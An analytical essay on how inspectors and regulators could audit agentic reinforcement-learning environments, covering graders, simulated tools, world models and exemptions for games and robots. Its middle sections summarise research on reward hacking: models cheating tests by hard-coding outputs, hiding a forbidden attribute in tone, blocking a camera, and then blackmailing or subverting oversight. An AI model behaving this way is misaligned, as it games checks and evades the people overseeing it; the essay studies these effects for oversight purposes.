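Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, compared three graders on the same kind of task. Their environments are imitation services, such as shops and travel sites, each with a database. The model-only grader reads the record of the attempt. The code-only grader compares the database before and after, and checks the final answer. The combined grader passes the code's findings to a language model, which makes the decision. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes with each grader and tested them on outside benchmarks. The scores for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, were:

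| Grader used in training | BFCLv3 (calling tools) | τ²-bench (customer service, one attempt) | MCP-Universe (real MCP servers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 61.3 | 36.7 | 8.4 |
| Model only | 65.4 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| Code only | 65.0 | 29.5 | 8.4 |
| Combined | 70.2 | 39.0 | 12.3 |

Across all three sizes and four measures, the combined grader came first in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other. The paper describes model-only grading as the weakest, but in its figures that grader beat code-only grading in 8 of the 12. The customer-service column is the most useful to an inspector because training with either single grader left the model worse than before, while training with the combined grader improved it. Someone who had examined the tasks and tools but not the grader could not have predicted whether training would help or hurt the model.

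Code-only grading can deny credit to a correct attempt when the environment fails, for example when a timeout leaves a record half updated. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the same fault in a project that trained a model to paint with code. Paintings got zero when the renderer timed out or the scorer was unavailable, until the developer changed the code to exclude those attempts. An inspector who finds many zeros in a log should check how many came from such failures.

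Small terms in the reward can have side effects. Wang and colleagues end an attempt with a score of −1 if the model formats a tool call incorrectly. Their 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on a set of hallucination tests, where calling a tool can be the wrong response, and they suspect that the penalty discouraged refusals.

They also had language models judge 100 attempts five times each. The "reward flip rate" was 9.2% for GPT-5.1 and 23.7% for the open-source Qwen3.5. This rate measures consistency, so a judge that passed every attempt would have a flip rate of zero.

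Measuring accuracy requires someone to supply the correct verdicts. *ARE* (Meta Superintelligence Labs, 2025) does this for a simulated phone with email, messaging and calendar apps. For each task, a person writes down the smallest set of state-changing actions that would complete it. The grader then tries to match each of these to one of the model's actions. Details such as which email the model answered must match exactly, while a language model compares the wording of messages. The grader also checks the order and timing of actions, but it ignores actions that only read information, because there are many reasonable ways to look things up.

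Meta tested this grader on 450 attempts that people had labelled as successes or failures, and compared it with a language model that simply received the actions and the criteria. Both used the same underlying model.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| ARE verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of passed attempts that were successful, so nearly half of the attempts that the language model passed were failures. Recall is the share of successful attempts that the grader passed. Matching actions one by one is stricter than comparing the database at the end. A model that puts a meeting in the wrong place and then moves it would pass an end-state comparison but fail action matching. A model that sends the right message through the wrong app would also fail, which may be harsher than a user would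 want.

The 450 attempts came from running models on a benchmark, where no training had pushed them to exploit the grader. When Meta did use the grader in reinforcement learning, a model found ways to cheat it, and the team added a check that messages made sense overall. The 98% agreement is therefore good evidence that the grader works well in testing, but weaker evidence that it works well in training.

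A grader can also work as written and still reward the wrong thing. OpenEnv's *Pelican SVG Environment* asks a model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. One part of the grader checks the geometry, such as whether the drawing has two wheels of similar size at the same height. Another part asks a vision model what the picture shows. The maintainers ran four short training runs, three with the geometry check alone and one with both parts, and the training reward rose in all four.

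They then scored fresh drawings. Two geometry-only runs of a 1.7-billion-parameter model had raised the geometry score from about 0.37 to 0.62 and 0.64, but the score for resembling a pelican on a bicycle stayed below 0.02. Two equal circles, a bar between them and a blob on top were enough for full marks on geometry. Adding the vision model didn't help, because it gave almost every drawing zero, which left almost no difference between attempts for the model being trained to learn from. An inspector who read that grader would see that recognisable animals carried 65% of the weight, and might wrongly conclude that the trained model had learned to draw them. Two vision models gave the same drawing 0.64 and 0.88 on the recognisability part, so an inventory entry should name the judging model and its version.

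### Why the reward does not reveal what the model learned

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend, like the exception for a single leap day. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of models that learned to reward hack in coding environments from its production training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models went on to cooperate with malicious actors and try to subvert oversight. The graders in those environments scored only code, so no inspector could have found these behaviours by reading the graders.

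Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They made the tests incorrect for 103 coding problems, and the prompt hinted at two ways to cheat, exiting before the tests ran or hard-coding the expected outputs. Models that learned to cheat also scored higher on tests of misbehaviour, including one where the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague.

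The researchers then added a statement to the training prompt that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The models still learned to cheat, but their misbehaviour scores were close to those of models that had never learned to. In another version, the researchers first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. This model spoke of reward hacking more favourably, but after the same reinforcement learning it scored 0.37 to 0.55 per run, against 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without either change. The problems and tests were the same in all three cases, so the outcome depended on the prompt and the earlier training, which an inspector would not find in the grader.

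Other groups have found weaker effects. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They caution that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars make it hard to draw conclusions about changing the prompt. Another replication, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, reports reward hacking but no egregious misalignment. So a flawed grader doesn't prove that the resulting model is dangerous either.

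Different models can also learn different things from the same flaw. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader. After training on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models used new ones more often whether or not the researchers asked them to cheat, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

EleutherAI's collection also has a secure grader, which suggests that an inspector could rescore the final state of each of a developer's recorded attempts with a stricter grader. Attempts that passed the original grader but failed the stricter one would be possible cases of reward hacking. This check would show what the model did in the environment, but not what it carried over to other tasks.

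### The same grader with a different assignment of reward

Even identical scores can train a model differently, depending on which actions receive the credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the action at turn $t$ with its own reward and the later ones:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose setting $\gamma$ to 0, so that each action gets credit only for its own reward. This is *myopic optimisation*. To keep the model useful on longer tasks, an overseer can add to $r_t$ an estimate of how much the action will help later. The estimate has to come from the overseer's judgment, without waiting to see what happens.

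One of the MONA experiments has two turns. The model first writes tests for a programming problem and gets a reward if the tests are valid and correct, whether or not they are thorough. It then writes a program and gets a reward for passing its own tests. For example, thorough tests might earn 0.9 and the program 0.5, while trivial tests also earn 0.9 and the program earns 1. With $\gamma = 1$, ordinary training credits the first turn with 1.4 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits the first turn with 0.9 in both cases, so training does not favor trivial tests.

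The models behaved as this arithmetic predicts. Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same supervision. The ordinary method got higher rewards in training, but the MONA model wrote better programs, as measured by separate, high-quality tests.

In a second experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, but the MONA model did not. In one run, the researchers accidentally set the grader to reward mentions of nationality instead of penalising them. The ordinary model still hid nationality in the tone, probably because it already tended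 not to mention it before training. An inspector who read that grader would have expected the model to mention nationality openly.

The third experiment was a small grid game in which a model could block a camera and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original released data that one ordinary learner cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA learner never did. Heath also ran trials with a learned overseer in place of the perfect one. In the best trial, the learner never cheated but completed the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath attributes the lower rate to too little training.

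MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as hard-coding the expected outputs. Cheating also returned in the loan experiment when the overseer's estimate came from letting a frozen copy of a model finish the task. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, partly because it may reduce performance.

A regulator might still like a method that gives a model less reason to plan around its overseer. But an environment that uses myopic training would still count as agentic, since the model acts over several turns, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a model trained this way can still pursue longer plans. An inspector needs the discount factor and the rule for assigning rewards to turns. These are often in the training configuration, so a digest of the grader would not cover them.

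### Declaring what a grader receives

A developer can also declare which parts of an attempt its graders receive. One important part is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), it may contain information that training discourages a model from showing in its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. If graders penalised such reasoning, a model could learn to leave it out, much as the loan model learned to avoid the forbidden word. Withholding the chain of thought from graders reduces the pressure to do so but doesn't remove it, because a high score for the final answer also makes the reasoning before it more probable.

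A developer can get this kind of declaration wrong by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally received the chain of thought in some of the training for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the incident. An inspector should therefore ask for a sample of the exact text the harness sent to each grader and compare it with the developer's declaration.

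## Tools simulated by models and learned world models

A language model can also simulate the tools in an environment. When the model in training calls a tool, the harness passes the call to a second model, the *simulator*, along with a description of the tool and a record of the current state. The simulator then writes what the tool would have returned. If the call is to book a seat on a flight that the record lists as full, the simulator should reply that no seats are available. The model in training reads this reply as it would one from an airline's server, although there is no airline, database or sandbox.

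Developers use simulators mainly because real tools are slow to build and awkward to use at scale. Live services need access keys, limit the number of requests and change without warning. (Some developers instead have software write working tools as code, which a later section covers.)

### How SynthTools builds and checks a tool

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline run almost entirely by language models. It starts from 100 fields, such as finance and retail. A model divides each field into subdomains, proposes tasks for each, and writes tools for each task. Financial trading, for example, leads to options strategies, then to estimating the volatility of an option, and finally to a "Black Scholes Calculator", named after a standard formula for pricing options. The tool's entry consists of a description, the inputs and their types, the error messages, and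 the output format, with no code that calculates a price.

The simulator handles each tool call in two stages. In the first, ordinary code checks the tool's name, the required inputs and their types, and a language model checks rules that depend on meaning, such as whether a customer exists in the state record. If either check fails, the simulator returns an error. In the second stage, the model writes a reply based on the state record if the record covers the request, and otherwise makes up a plausible one.

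Castellani and colleagues made 8 to 10 test calls to each tool to find unreliable ones. Some calls had missing or malformed inputs, some broke one of the tool's own rules, and some were valid. Another language model judged the replies, and the pipeline dropped tools with more than one mistake. This left 73,883 of 85,447 tools across 6,800 environments. Testing used about 97% of the tokens spent on each environment. The judge was right in 680 of the 698 cases where the researchers knew the correct verdict.

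The simulator's replies matched those of the real tools in 151 of 161 calls on ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are ordinary programs. In the larger test, the judge accepted 86% of replies, though another table gives 94% for what appears to be the same test. In more than half of its mistakes, the simulator returned an error for a valid call, and in only 10% it reported success for a call that should have failed.

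These checks can pass a wrong reply when the state record doesn't contain the answer, because the reply then only has to be reasonable. The options calculator, for example, could return a wrong price and pass. Mistakes also accumulate over an episode. One SynthTools task handles the return of two faulty products in eight calls, which include checking eligibility, restocking the items and refunding $649.48 through the payment company Stripe. If each reply independently had an 86% chance of being right, all eight would be right about 30% of the time. With a 94% chance, they would all be right about 61% of the time. The true rate could be higher, because ordinary calls may be easier than the test calls and the pipeline can retry bad replies.

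### Practice with a prompted simulator

Castellani and colleagues tested whether skills learned from simulated tools carry over to working ones. They had a model attempt tasks with simulated tools, then trained smaller models to imitate about 23,000 of its recorded attempts. One 4-billion-parameter model improved from 76.1% to 81.3% on API-Bank, which has working versions of common services, and from 43.2% to 53.8% on the live part of a function-calling benchmark. This is reasonable evidence of transfer, but the models were trained by imitation rather than on rewards for their own actions.

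Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. OpenAI's o4-mini simulated the tools and served as the grader. Its prompt contained the tool specifications, the reply format, the episode history and one sample attempt. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on office tasks that needed one application, such as a calendar, and tested it on tasks that needed two or three. They also ran the same training in the benchmark's own software.

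| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning in the real software | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with the simulator | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Surprisingly, the simulated software trained the model better than the real software did. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave more helpful errors. In one case, its error message identified a clash between a meeting and a lunch break, while the real software returned a fixed failure message. An inspector who knew only which software was being simulated would have missed this extra guidance.

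Reinforcement learning added less in simulated customer service, where it raised the same base model's score from 40.1 to 42.8. Most of the gain came from the earlier imitation stage, which had raised the score from 14.7 to 40.1. For that stage, a stronger model wrote each practice episode in a single response, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and the tools' replies, without running any of it in a simulator.

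### Learned world models

The simulators so far were general-purpose language models with a suitable prompt. A *learned world model* is a network trained specifically to predict an environment's next observation, usually from recordings of the real thing. For text, the prediction can be written as

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\; o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t, a_t)$$

where $c$ describes the environment, $o$ stands for observations, $a$ for actions, and $\theta$ for the world model's weights. A policy can then practise against the predictions. It chooses an action, reads the predicted observation and chooses again.

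*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamGym, a system in which the world model also predicts the reward. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on public recordings of agents at work. At each step, the model receives the history, the task and a few similar past experiences, reasons in writing, and produces the next state. It also invents variations on tasks that the policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, because the policy can learn from comparing a group of attempts only when their results differ.

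Chen and colleagues compared this with training in the original environments: WebShop (an imitation online shop), ALFWorld (household tasks), and WebArena (realistic websites). The table gives percentage success rates for one 8-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO.

| Training | Real steps taken by the policy | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 80,000 | 65.0 | 70.9 | 6.1 |
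| DreamGym only | 0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 9.1 |
| DreamGym, then original environment | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

Across three policies and two training algorithms, training in DreamGym alone did worse than real training in all six ALFWorld comparisons, by 2 to 9 percentage points, and better in all six on WebArena. The WebArena result is weaker evidence because that environment is hard to reset and real training there barely worked. The paper's text reports success rates above 30% on WebArena, but no figure in its table exceeds 14.5%. The mixed method's results are more convincing, because it beat full real training in 15 of 18 comparisons with a sixteenth of the real steps. Skills carried over between the two web environments but much less well from the web to household tasks.

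Newer systems cover harder work, and *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps a simple sandbox in which the model being trained can read and edit files, but simulates the running of code. In the calendar task, the model would edit the actual program. When it ran the program on 29 February, one world model would predict what Python would print, and a second would write the test report and the score. Both world models are given a correct fix that is hidden from the model being trained. A 32-billion-parameter model rose from 6.2% to 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified after imitation learning, and to 55.0% after reinforcement learning, without executing a repository's code in training.

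*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen language model team, describes a single world model for seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search, Android phones and desktop computers. The team trained it on more than 10 million recorded interactions. Training a policy in about 4,000 simulated digital-assistant environments then improved its results on two assistant benchmarks. The team says it uses a simulator more for control than for lower cost. For example, the simulator can return partial search results so that the policy has to keep looking, or imitate systems where a real mistake would be irreversible.

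Visual world models usually work on a compressed version of what a camera or screen shows. In *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), an encoder $E$ turns an image into a short list of numbers, $s_t = E(o_t)$, and a predictor $P$ estimates the next list from the current one and the action, $\hat{s}_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)$. A policy can practise on these predictions without seeing another image. A planner can instead try out many sequences of actions in the predictor, carry out the first few steps of the best one, and plan again. The planner needs no trained policy, so a world model and a planner can together act as an agent that has never had a practice episode.

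Maes and colleagues point out that a world model's predictions may match familiar recordings even when the model gets the underlying dynamics wrong, especially for events such as collisions that the recordings seldom contain. They therefore test models after changing colours, shapes or masses. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies a similar idea to tool use by varying the wording of requests and the list of tools during training, so that a policy depends less on the quirks of one simulator.

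Finding a world model doesn't prove that a developer trained a policy in it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to estimate how well a new agent would perform without running it in the real environment.

### The evidence that remains

Simulation removes much of what an inspector would look for in a sandbox, though some of it has a substitute.

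| Usual evidence | With a simulator | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | None, or a plain file store | The starting state in the simulator's prompt |
| Source code of the tools | Little beyond input checks | Tool descriptions and error messages |
| Database or files | A state record, or only the conversation | State records from the start and end of episodes |
| Network rules and traffic | No contact with the imitated service | Simulated replies, which show what the model practised reaching |
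| A real service's own logs | None | Usage records from whoever hosts the simulator |
| Grader code | Often a prompt or a set of weights | Reference answers and a sample of graded attempts |

In the Qwen team's terminal example, the simulator's prompt lists the operating system, installed packages and working directory. It then tells the simulator to behave like a machine with 2 gigabytes of free disk space, on which a large installation fails halfway. An inspector could see from this which difficulty the developer wanted the policy to practise.

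The same prompt shows how a truthful declaration could mislead. One of its sample turns simulates downloading a code repository from GitHub, with the simulator writing the progress messages. If asked which outside computers the model could reach, a developer would correctly answer "none", even though the model was practising how to use the internet. Likewise, the simulated refund in SynthTools never reaches Stripe, but a policy can still learn from it how to issue a refund.

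Inspectors also can't rerun an episode and count on getting the same result. Li and colleagues used settings under which o4-mini could reply differently to the same action each time, and a company may withdraw a hosted model. The stored rollouts then become the main record of what the policy experienced. If the conversation is also the only record of the state, as it may be for a simulated search engine, deleting the rollouts destroys the record of the state too.

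A learned world model leaves extra evidence because somebody had to record the environments it imitates. The Qwen team collected much of its data by running containers, terminals and virtual machines, so an inspector could look for those. DreamGym's recordings can be traced to public datasets. A prompted simulator such as Simia, built by Li and colleagues, may leave no evidence of this kind beyond a few sample episodes.

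### Whether simulated practice is agentic

The second section's definition requires at least two turns, and actions that uncover information or change something that matters later. The product return meets both requirements because the model makes eight calls, later steps depend on earlier ones, and the recorded stock rises from 0 to 2. Simulated calls can also uncover information, as when a model looks up a customer's details in Simia and the simulator returns a made-up date of birth that nobody could have worked out from the prompt. The simulated return therefore belongs at tier 3, just as it would if a database held the stock count.

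This classification faces serious objections. The setup consists only of the two models and some stored text, so the policy cannot damage a server or spend anyone's money while it trains. A regulator worried about accidents like the attack on Hugging Face would have little reason to restrict such training, and might prefer developers to use it. The definition would also cover much harmless-looking role-play, such as a detective story in which one model questions another.

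However, the tiers are meant to reflect what a model learns, and the experiments above suggest that it learns much the same skills from simulated tools as from real ones. If simulated practice didn't count, a developer could train agents under a tool-only rule by replacing its sandboxes with simulators. It seems better to classify simulated and real tools alike and record separately that the training involved no real system. A regulator could then be more lenient about accidents in simulated training without exempting it from the rule.

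The boundary is harder to draw when one model writes both the agent's words and the tools' replies in a single response. Such an exercise has one turn, which puts it at tier 0. If every imagined reply counted as a turn, ordinary reasoning would be agentic whenever a model considered what might happen next. An inspector could use the mask described in the first section, which separates the policy's words from everything else, and count only masked replies as turns. Li and colleagues trained on the agent's words in their invented episodes and masked the tools' replies, treating those replies as coming from outside.

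That test would fail if a developer trained on the whole text without a mask. It also misses a second use of *Qwen-AgentWorld*, in which the model learns to predict the environment's replies and is then used as the agent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that this preparation improved results on seven agent benchmarks. Calling all such prediction agentic would include any model trained on computer logs. A narrower solution is to extend the duty proposed in the third section, which requires developers to declare recordings of agents at work. It would also cover invented episodes and recordings used to train world models.

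### What a declaration would have to name

For a simulated environment, an inventory entry would need several items that an ordinary one lacks:

- the simulator's name and version, with a digest of its weights if the developer holds them
- the full prompt, including any instructions that vary between episodes
- the tool descriptions, and the state records from the start and end of each episode
- the real systems that the simulator imitates, listed separately from those the model could reach
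- the recordings that trained the simulator, and the environments they came from
- any correct answers that the simulator or the judging model receives
- measured error rates, and how the developer obtained them

The first item is the hardest to verify. A developer that rents its simulator from another company doesn't have the weights, so it cannot compute their digest. The host would have to confirm which version it served on which dates, and inspectors could use its usage records to check whether the number of calls fits the declared number of training episodes.

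## Games, physics simulators and robots

Researchers trained programs on board games, Atari video games and simulated robot bodies long before language models could simulate airlines and payment companies. Nearly all of these environments count as agentic under the definition in the second section. Chess belongs at tier 3 because a program makes dozens of moves in an episode, and each move changes the board for the later ones. Training in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, is also tier 3. A policy repeatedly sets the force at each joint of a simulated body, and the simulator calculates where the limbs go next. The reward might be the distance walked. A robot that practises on a real warehouse floor reaches tier 4, because the boxes it moves stay where it puts them. Judged by tier alone, that robot would attract more scrutiny than a language model that repairs code.

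A more careful formal definition would still have this problem. In the one Luo and colleagues use, the states can be a robot's joint angles or a dialogue's history, and the actions can be motor forces or calls to outside software. This definition covers both chess and customer service, although a chess program can only play chess.

### General methods and narrow programs

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces how game-playing programs improved. Early chess programs searched ahead through possible moves and scored positions using knowledge written in by programmers. In 2013, a neural network learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of learning with a randomised search and *self-play*, in which a program practises against itself. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one, at least a decade sooner than experts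 had expected.

Plaat describes this history as a move from narrow intelligence towards "somewhat more general intelligence", but the gain in generality was mainly in the method. DeepMind's later AlphaZero used one algorithm for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and trained a separate network for each. An inspector who read only AlphaZero's source code might take it for a general system. Examining the trained networks would show that each was specialised for one game.

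Control systems can be just as narrow. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported training a network in a simulator to shape the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor by adjusting its magnets. The network then did this in the real reactor. It was highly autonomous, since no person could approve each adjustment, but it had no other use. Luo and colleagues note that policies with superhuman scores can fail badly after small changes to their environment. This is another reason to doubt that such training normally produces general skill.

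DeepMind trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on known protein structures rather than in an environment where it could act. An inventory of environments would therefore have no entry for AlphaFold, and a tool-only rule wouldn't require one.

### Exemptions in a draft agreement to halt AI development

Aguirre classifies narrow, controllable agents as tools, and even a proposal to halt the development of more capable AI would allow them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause a catastrophe, has drafted a treaty for the United States and China to lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote the draft, say in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer to limit training by what the finished system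 can do. Since nobody can predict that with confidence, they use the amount of computation as a proxy.

The draft sets its limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP need no oversight. A run at that threshold would take 16 NVIDIA H100 chips about a week. Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, developers must report the run and use only methods from an approved list. (The draft is inconsistent about whether they also need permission.) Runs above $10^{24}$ are prohibited. For further training of existing models, the prohibition starts at $10^{23}$.

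Games are not exempt from these limits, because the definition of a training run explicitly includes reinforcement learning and self-play. A chess network trained from scratch seems to fall under the $10^{24}$ limit, while an existing language model trained further on games falls under the $10^{23}$ limit. This difference makes sense if the language model is the greater concern. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGo fits awkwardly into their categories.

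The draft would let an international technical body approve training for self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities that the body considers safe, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP. A separate article encourages research on specific applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks", as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement keeps the same thresholds and lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation among the permitted applications.

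The proviso about general capabilities is difficult to apply. An auditor can measure FLOP, but the draft gives no measure of whether a warehouse robot advances general cognition, and leaves such questions to officials. Developers would have to provide their code and data for runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP, which should include the environments. Officials would normally not see this material for smaller runs.

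### What language models learn from a single environment

The case for exempting games and robots would be weaker if training in one narrow environment made a model better at other things. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested this with two open language models of 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each copy of a model in a single environment, then tested it in all five: WebShop (online shopping), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (a text game about crafting Minecraft items), ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and BabyAI (following instructions in a small grid world). The table gives the change in score, out of 100, compared with the untrained model.

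| Trained in | 3B, same environment | 3B, average of the other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, training raised scores by about 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger one in the environment used for training, but by a little over 3 points in other environments. Across the 40 combinations of model, training environment and different test environment, the score rose in 28 and fell in 12.

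Practice in SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, which is unsurprising because both environments reward good searching. In one example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping instruction into the search bar, while the trained one searched for the important details. More surprisingly, training on TextCraft, a crafting game, improved the larger model in all four other environments, including a gain of almost 10 points in WebShop. The smaller model got slightly worse in three of the four. Even an inspector who knew everything about TextCraft could not have predicted the direction of the effect without knowing the model's size.

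The worst result came from training in BabyAI, after which the larger model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues think this happened because BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step and the model came to depend on the list. This can't be the full explanation, since the smaller model's WebShop score nearly doubled after the same training.

These experiments provide only limited evidence about general skill. In all five environments the model writes out some reasoning and then a command, so part of the gain may come from practice with that format. Xi and colleagues tested the models only in other environments, so the results don't show whether training on a game can improve a model's maths or its answers to ordinary questions. Still, they are enough to reject a blanket exemption for games, because some of what a language model learns by playing one can carry over to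 other work.

Developers can also build broad skills gradually. Training the larger model on TextCraft after WebShop barely lowered its WebShop score, from 86.5 to 86.3. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as training on a mixture, although performance dropped more in ALFWorld and SearchQA. An inspector should therefore count the environments in a model's whole training history, because each run might look narrow on its own.

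### One network trained on thousands of environments

Models other than language models can also learn a wide range of tasks. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (Kulak, 2026) describes LDM-v0, a single network that imitates thousands of specialists. Kulak, of NeoInstinct, collected 146 public libraries of environments that used the Gym interface or its successor, and put each library in its own container. The libraries held about 15,000 environments, including video games, robot arms, drones, electricity grids, financial trading, inventory management and cybersecurity.

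For each library, software tested standard reinforcement-learning algorithms on five environments and used the best three algorithms to train specialists, each for 3 million steps in a single environment. Kulak discarded specialists that hadn't clearly improved or that scored below 95% of the best one's score. About 4,000 remained, covering some 3,000 environments. The software then recorded what each finished specialist would do in the situations saved during training, which gave 9.3 billion examples. LDM-v0 learned to predict these actions from the earlier observations, actions and rewards.

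Kulak scored the result on a scale where 0% is a specialist's performance at the start of its training and 100% is its performance at the end. LDM-v0, with 308 million parameters, matched the specialists in about 1,000 environments and reached at least 80% in more than 1,600. It scored below 80% in the rest, nearly half of the total. A version more than twice as large did little better, though it also trained with smaller batches.

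These scores all come mainly from environments that LDM-v0 had trained on. Kulak says it is unclear whether the network learned strategies that transfer or mostly memorised how to behave in each environment. A network with 1,000 separate skills may be unable to handle a new situation. That range of skills could still matter to a regulator, because one set of weights can drive a simulated car, trade shares and perform cybersecurity exercises.

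### Four ways to draw the line

A regulator could exempt narrow systems based on the kind of network, the breadth of its environments, the amount of computation or the domain. Four examples help to compare these rules. The first three are a chess engine that learns through self-play, a warehouse robot whose small network is trained from scratch in one simulator, and a language model that trains on a text game. The fourth is a robot controller that trains in the same simulator as the warehouse robot but is built on a *vision-language model*, a network that has already learned from large collections of images and text.

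It seems right to exempt the chess engine and the warehouse robot and to cover the other two. Of those two, the controller is more debatable because a company might use it only to move boxes. But its network already has general knowledge, and learning to act on that knowledge could be useful well beyond the warehouse.

| Rule | Chess engine | Warehouse robot | Language model on a text game | Controller built on a vision-language model |
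|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover language models and networks built on them | Exempt | Exempt | Covered | Covered |
| Cover networks trained in many unrelated environments | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Cover training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP | Depends on the amount of self-play | Probably exempt | Probably exempt | Probably exempt |
| Exempt games and robots with specific tasks | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

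*Computation* does poorly because teaching an existing model to act can take little compute. By a common rule of thumb, generating text and learning from it takes about eight operations per parameter for each token. A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore process about 180 billion tokens before it reached the reporting threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP. That is enough for more than 20 million episodes of 8,192 tokens each, while the coding run by Mehta and colleagues in the first section used about 13,800 episodes. LDM-v0's final training would also fall below the threshold. It took six days on 16 H200 chips, which have about the same peak speed as H100s, so it can't have used much more than $8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. This estimate leaves out the training of the specialists. Scher and colleagues designed their limits to stop much larger models, and the limits may do that well.

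Exempting environments by *domain* is the easiest rule to apply and to abuse. TextCraft is a game, and moving boxes is a specific task for a robot, so the rule would exempt both of the cases that a regulator should cover. A condition like the one in the MIRI draft, that the work must not advance general capabilities, would fix this in principle, but the regulator would then need some other way to decide whether the work met it.

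A test based on *breadth* would identify LDM-v0, but it would miss a language model that practises in one environment and brings its general knowledge from earlier training. Breadth is also hard to measure. Kulak warns that some libraries contain many closely related tasks, so 135 environments from one library may add less variety than three from different fields. Counting domains would be more sensible, though someone would have to decide whether, for example, drones and cars belong to the same domain.

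A rule based on the *kind of network* gives the right answer in all four cases. Luo and colleagues found that the research literature has split in a similar way, into work based on language models and work on specialised domains. But the rule misses LDM-v0, which has the same basic architecture as the Llama language models and was never trained on text. In early experiments, Kulak found no measurable benefit from starting with a language model's weights, so a developer might lose nothing by leaving them out to avoid the rule.

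The best option is probably to consider both the kind of network and the breadth of its training, exempting a system only if its network started from random weights and had trained in a single domain throughout its history. This rule would exempt the chess engine and the warehouse robot but cover the other two cases and LDM-v0. It would also cover some harmless products, such as a warehouse robot that uses a language model to understand spoken instructions. A regulator could license those individually.

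An inspector can't tell from the environment's files whether a system meets this test, because the warehouse robot and the vision-language controller train with the same simulator, tasks and grader and differ only in their starting weights. The inspector would have to find the starting weights in the training run's settings and trace where they came from.

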